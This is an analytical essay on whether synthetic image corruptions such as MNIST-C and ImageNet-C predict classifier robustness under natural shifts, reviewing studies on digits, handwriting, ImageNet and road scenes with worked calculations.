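The most direct evidence on ranking comes from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*. They used several methods to train a simple CNN on 10,000 MNIST digits, then tested the resulting models on MNIST-C and on digits from other sources. Two of those sources, USPS (handwritten digits from US mail) and SVHN (Street View house numbers), represent natural shifts. They averaged the scores over five training runs.

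| Training | MNIST-C | USPS | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.20% | 79.27% | 33.41% |
| Greyscale images | 89.15% | 80.45% | 36.06% |
| Random colour and contrast changes | 89.48% | 79.18% | 39.61% |
| Fixed edge filter | 87.89% | 78.60% | 48.34% |
| Mixed augmentations | 89.54% | 79.31% | 39.07% |
| Penalty on using small patches | 89.34% | 79.95% | 36.08% |
| Random convolutions | 90.94% | 82.08% | 54.95% |
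| Random convolutions, blended with the original image | 91.62% | 83.36% | 57.52% |
| The same, with mixed augmentations | 91.40% | 84.39% | 62.07% |

The MNIST-C average did not predict accuracy on realistic shifts here. The ordinary network scored 88.20% on MNIST-C but 33.41% on house numbers. Even on USPS, which also consists of handwritten digits, its accuracy was 9 points lower than on MNIST-C.

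MNIST-C scores appear to predict rankings better, but nine networks are too few to establish this. Across the nine rows, the correlation with MNIST-C is 0.91 for USPS and 0.76 for SVHN. The three versions of random convolutions score highest on every test set, and without them the correlations fall to 0.53 and −0.38. The negative correlation depends on one method, the edge filter, which has the lowest score of the remaining six on MNIST-C and the highest on SVHN. Leaving it out as well gives 0.88 for SVHN. Even if the nine networks were independent, which they aren't, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.76 would run from about 0.20 to 0.95.

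The edge filter's uneven results may come from how it handles backgrounds and noise. Like other difference filters, it ignores the brightness of a plain background, which should help with house numbers, but it responds strongly to noise. MNIST-C contains several kinds of noise but few realistic backgrounds. Separate scores for the 15 corruptions would show whether this is the reason, but Xu and colleagues give only the average.

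Random convolutions pass each training image through a filter with fresh random weights, which changes colours and textures but roughly preserves larger shapes. A filter one pixel wide only recolours the image, and negative weights can turn a light digit on black into a dark digit on white. The house numbers in SVHN include both light digits on dark backgrounds and dark digits on light ones, while MNIST-C has no full inversion. This may be why the blended version gained 24 points over ordinary training on SVHN but only 3.4 on MNIST-C. If so, an inversion test would have predicted the SVHN results better than the average over MNIST-C's 15 corruptions did.

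### Forecasting accuracy from thousands of altered sets

Altered digits can help with forecasting if unlabelled images from the place of use are available. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, used them to train a second program that predicts a classifier's accuracy:

1. Make 3,000 altered copies of the MNIST test set, each with a piece of a photograph behind the digits and three of six further changes, such as rotation and brightness.
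2. Run a LeNet-5 trained on plain MNIST on every copy and record its accuracy, using the original labels.
3. Summarise the network's internal features on each copy by their averages, their spread and their distance from the features of the training set.
4. Train a small network on 2,000 of these summaries to predict the accuracy, and use the other 1,000 for validation.
5. Give the small network the same summary for a new set of unlabelled images.

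The distance in step 3 is the Fréchet distance. For a single feature with mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁ on one set and m₂ and s₂ on the other, it is

(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)².

If a feature's mean goes from 2 to 5 and its spread goes from 1 to 3, the distance is 3² + 2² = 13. Across the altered digit sets, accuracy tended to be lower when the distance was larger, with a rank correlation of about −0.91.

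| | SVHN | USPS |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 25.46% | 64.08% |
| Forecast by the small network | 27.52% | 64.11% |
| Forecast by a straight line from the distance alone | 26.28% | 50.14% |
| Share of answers with over 70% confidence | 10.09% | 43.60% |

The small network's forecasts are remarkably close. Its error of 0.03 points on USPS is smaller than the sampling error in the measured accuracy, so luck must have helped. Two digit sets and one classifier are also a narrow basis for trusting the method elsewhere. Xu and colleagues' ordinary CNN scored 79.27% on USPS, 15 points more than this LeNet-5, so accuracy from MNIST to USPS varies between networks.

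Distance from the training images can be a poor predictor of accuracy on its own. When Deng and Zheng ran the same experiment on photographs, Caltech, a collection with simple backgrounds, was far from the training images but easy to classify. The straight line, which used only distance, predicted 79.77% accuracy on Caltech, but the true figure was 93.40%. The small network, which had more information about the images, predicted 89.39%.

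The method also assumes that the alterations in step 1 roughly cover the shifts that occur in use. Deng and Zheng note that it would still produce an estimate, but an incorrect one, for images from entirely different classes. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) tests label-free estimates on a wider range of shifts, including ordinary corruptions, blur and lighting changes that follow the depth of the scene, and several natural shifts. This range is a sounder basis for judging a forecasting method than two sets of digits.

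### New writers

Standard MNIST accuracy already measures how well a network reads digits from new writers, because no writer appears in both the training and test sets. But both groups of writers filled in the same kind of form for the same institution. The lecture-note test on newly written digits with thin strokes suggested that handwriting from elsewhere can be harder to read.

Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, assembled numbers from the NIST digits, taking all the digits in each number from one test writer. The best classifier misread 0.83% of single MNIST digits and 2.99% of five-digit ZIP codes. A ZIP code counted as misread if any of its digits was wrong.

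Reading a whole ZIP code is harder than reading one digit, so the higher error rate doesn't show that the handwriting was harder to read. If the classifier misread 0.83% of digits and its errors were independent, it would misread 1 − 0.9917⁵, or 4.1%, of the codes. The actual rate of 2.99% corresponds to about 0.6% per digit, which is better than on MNIST. Wagstaff points to the different mix of digits in ZIP codes. The mix of writers probably contributes too. High-school students wrote half of the MNIST test digits but made up only 500 of the 3,650 NIST writers, so a randomly chosen writer is usually a census employee with neater handwriting. Errors may also cluster, since bad handwriting can cause the classifier to misread two digits in the same code.

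Which classifier is better depends on the use. On cheque amounts, the classifier that misread the fewest amounts (3.32%) had a larger total error in dollars than one that misread 4.60%, because a mistake in the first digit changes the amount far more than a mistake in the last. Wagstaff also found that error rates on ZIP codes varied by region. In the area covering Colorado and Wyoming, the best classifier overall had an error rate 5 percentage points higher than a support vector machine's. The test has only about 100 codes per area on average, so that gap may amount to about five codes.

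The numbers are still made from separately cropped digits, so the test doesn't require a program to find where one digit ends and the next begins. Wagstaff warns that the writers may not be diverse enough to represent the wider population. The classifiers also have no scores on altered digits, so the results can't show whether controlled shifts predict performance on new writers.

*uTHCD-C*, a Tamil handwriting benchmark from October 2026, combines the two. It has 90,950 images of 156 characters and applies ten synthetic alterations at five severities. In its test on unseen writers, *uTHCD-C* reports each network's errors on altered characters relative to VGG16-BN's, so lower is better. The second column comes from one split of the data and the third from three.

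| Network | Writers also in training | Unseen writers |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.81 | 0.81 ± 0.03 |
| Swin | 0.85 | 0.92 ± 0.05 |
| EfficientNet | 0.88 | 1.14 ± 0.11 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.97 | 1.13 ± 0.24 |
| VGG16-BN | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SqueezeNet | 1.13 | 1.32 ± 0.09 |
| RegNet | 1.38 | 1.43 ± 0.11 |
| ShuffleNet | 1.61 | 2.15 ± 0.48 |
| MnasNet | 2.08 | 2.65 ± 0.59 |

The order hardly changes, except that EfficientNet and VGG16-BN swap places. This is useful evidence that a ranking on altered characters holds for new writers when the alterations stay the same. It doesn't isolate the effect of natural shift, because the unseen writers' characters are altered too and the benchmark gives no clean accuracy for them. MnasNet's rise from 2.08 to 2.65 could mean that it performed badly on new writers, or that VGG16-BN performed well. The benchmark's authors say their results don't establish how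 the networks would perform on naturally degraded documents.

Even among these synthetic shifts, the best network depends on the type of shift. ConvNeXt has the best overall score and averaged 97.3% under Gaussian noise, but it averaged only 61.5% under reduced contrast, where EfficientNet averaged 96.8%. Someone who used the overall ranking to choose a network for an archive of faded pages could easily choose the wrong one.

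### Effective robustness

Accurate networks tend to do well on many test sets, altered or not, so two shifted sets may rank networks alike because both mostly measure general accuracy. Taori and colleagues tried to remove this effect in their 2020 study of 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions.

They began with 78 models trained in the standard way and fitted a trend, β, that predicts accuracy under a shift from accuracy on the standard test set. A model's effective robustness ρ is the difference between its actual accuracy under the shift and the prediction:

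ρ = shifted accuracy − β(standard accuracy).

They replaced each accuracy p with its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), and then fitted a straight line to the trend. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain.

Suppose the trend lowers every logit by 0.5. A standard accuracy of 80% has a logit of 1.39, so the trend predicts a logit of 0.89, or an accuracy of 70.8%. The accuracies below are from Taori and colleagues' example, and the predictions come from this invented trend.

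| Model | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Prediction | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 70.8% | +4.2 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 84.5% | −8.5 points |

Model A is more robust, but model B still classifies more of the shifted images correctly. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted images compared with the same model without the robustness technique. Adversarially trained models show why both measures are needed. On a test of similar video frames, their effective robustness averaged +6.7 points, meaning that they lost less accuracy than expected for such inaccurate models. But their relative robustness was −8.5 points, so they were still less accurate on these frames than the same models without adversarial training.

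The main natural shift in the study was ImageNetV2, a new test set that researchers collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. Standard accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Among models with a robustness technique or extra training data, effective robustness on image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

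The correlation may have been low because there was little variation to predict. The best model reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Techniques developed on altered images helped on a larger natural shift, to paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. A combination of two data augmentation methods had an effective robustness of 11.2 points, and one adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

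The average over many corruptions may also hide better predictors. Brightness and Gaussian blur had higher correlations with natural shifts such as ImageNetV2 than many other corruptions did, but models trained on brightened or blurred images did not have substantial effective robustness on those shifts. A corruption score can therefore be a useful sign of robustness even if training on that corruption doesn't produce it.

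### Real snow, fog and darkness

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, a study of road scenes. They tested semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel as road, car, person and so on. The models had been trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. They applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to other Cityscapes images at severity 3 and compared the models' results on these images with their results on ACDC, a set of real driving scenes in snow, rain, fog and darkness.

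They scored each class by dividing the number of its pixels that the model labelled correctly by the number that belong to the class or that the model assigned to it. If a model finds 60 of 80 car pixels and wrongly labels 20 others as car, its score for cars is 60/100. The model's overall score is the average over classes. The last column of the table is the squared correlation, which is the share of variation in the real scores accounted for by a straight line that predicts them from the synthetic scores.

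| Synthetic condition | Real condition | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

The snow result is surprising because the synthetic snow looks quite unlike real snow. The frost corruption, which overlays a picture of ice crystals, predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. An alteration's resemblance to a real condition, or a shared name, is therefore a poor guide to whether it predicts performance. The weak result for night is less surprising, since the brightness corruption makes images lighter.

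Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real shifts and that researchers needn't photograph the real ones. The first claim is reasonable for an overall ranking of models like these, but the second goes too far, given the results for fog and night. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the drop in performance. If every model's score in real snow were half its score in synthetic snow, the correlation would be 1, but a forecast based on the synthetic score would be twice the true score.

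### How both correlations can be right

The figures 0.24 and 0.759 are not directly comparable, because Taori and colleagues removed the part of shifted accuracy that standard accuracy predicts, while Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger study from the same research group, included 76 segmentation models and found that those with better scores on clean images also tend to do better on corrupted ones. Some of the 0.759 must therefore come from better models scoring well on both tests that Agnihotri and colleagues compared.

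A standard formula shows how much this could matter. Let r be the correlation between synthetic and real scores, and let p and q be the correlations of clean performance with each of them. With clean performance held constant, the correlation is

(r − pq) / √((1 − p²)(1 − q²)).

With r = 0.759, if p and q are both 0.8, the result is (0.759 − 0.64)/0.36, or 0.33. If both are 0.5, it is 0.68. The road-scene result could therefore be close to Taori and colleagues' figure or well above it, depending on the correlations p and q, which the researchers could calculate from scores they already have.

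The shifts also differ in kind. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs with no particular increase in noise, blur or bad weather, so there is little reason to expect a test of those conditions to predict performance on it. ACDC, by contrast, contains some of the conditions that the corruptions imitate. The tasks also differ, since the ImageNetV2 study scores one label per image and the ACDC study scores every pixel.

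Which correlation matters depends on the decision. Someone choosing among finished models can use raw scores, because it doesn't matter to them whether a model does well through general accuracy or special robustness. But if clean accuracy predicts the ranking on realistic shifts just as well, the corruption test adds nothing to the choice. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training technique makes models more robust has to account for clean accuracy. This is hard on MNIST because good networks all score about 99% on clean digits, and small differences between them are mostly chance.

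### Recent models on altered images

The ImageNet study covers models from 2020 and earlier. Newer models were trained on far larger and more varied image collections, but alterations still affect them unevenly. *Unlocking the Potential of Vision Foundation Models for Multi-Task Dense Prediction* (2026) adapts a large pretrained image model to several tasks at once. The model's segmentation score fell from 84.48 on clean photographs to 47.50 (56% of the clean score) under the strongest Gaussian noise, but only to 81.95 (97%) under the strongest contrast reduction.

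Noise did the most damage to this model, whereas some simple MNIST networks classify heavily noisy digits with little loss of accuracy but fail when the digit moves off centre. Noise can hide the faint textures and small objects in a photograph more easily than it can hide a digit, which is a large, bright shape on black. An order of difficulty found on digits is therefore unlikely to hold for photographs.

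Users can tell a model that takes both images and text that an image is corrupted, a possible remedy that digit classifiers don't offer. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested this on small models of roughly two to four billion parameters and found that the warning didn't reliably help. In a typical comparison, it changed whether the answer was correct in only 48 of 765 cases.

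The same experiments measured how corruption changes a model's internal features. Up to 30% of the change was the same for every image under noise and reduced contrast, but almost none was under motion blur, elastic distortion or JPEG compression. A transformation that applies one simple formula to the pixels can still change each image's features differently, so a single correction learned from a few examples may not work on the rest.

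*RemoteShield* (2026), which deals with satellite and aerial images, says earlier studies of multimodal models found similar variation, with the effect of a corruption depending on the task and the model family. A ranking from one kind of image or question therefore needs checking before anyone applies it to another.

None of these experiments used MNIST or paired synthetic alterations with a matching natural shift. A direct test would run a few dozen current models on altered digits and real scans of handwritten forms, along with clean versions of each. Researchers could use the clean scores to see how much of any agreement between the two sets of results comes from general accuracy. They would need labels for the scans to compare how much accuracy the models lose as well as how they rank.
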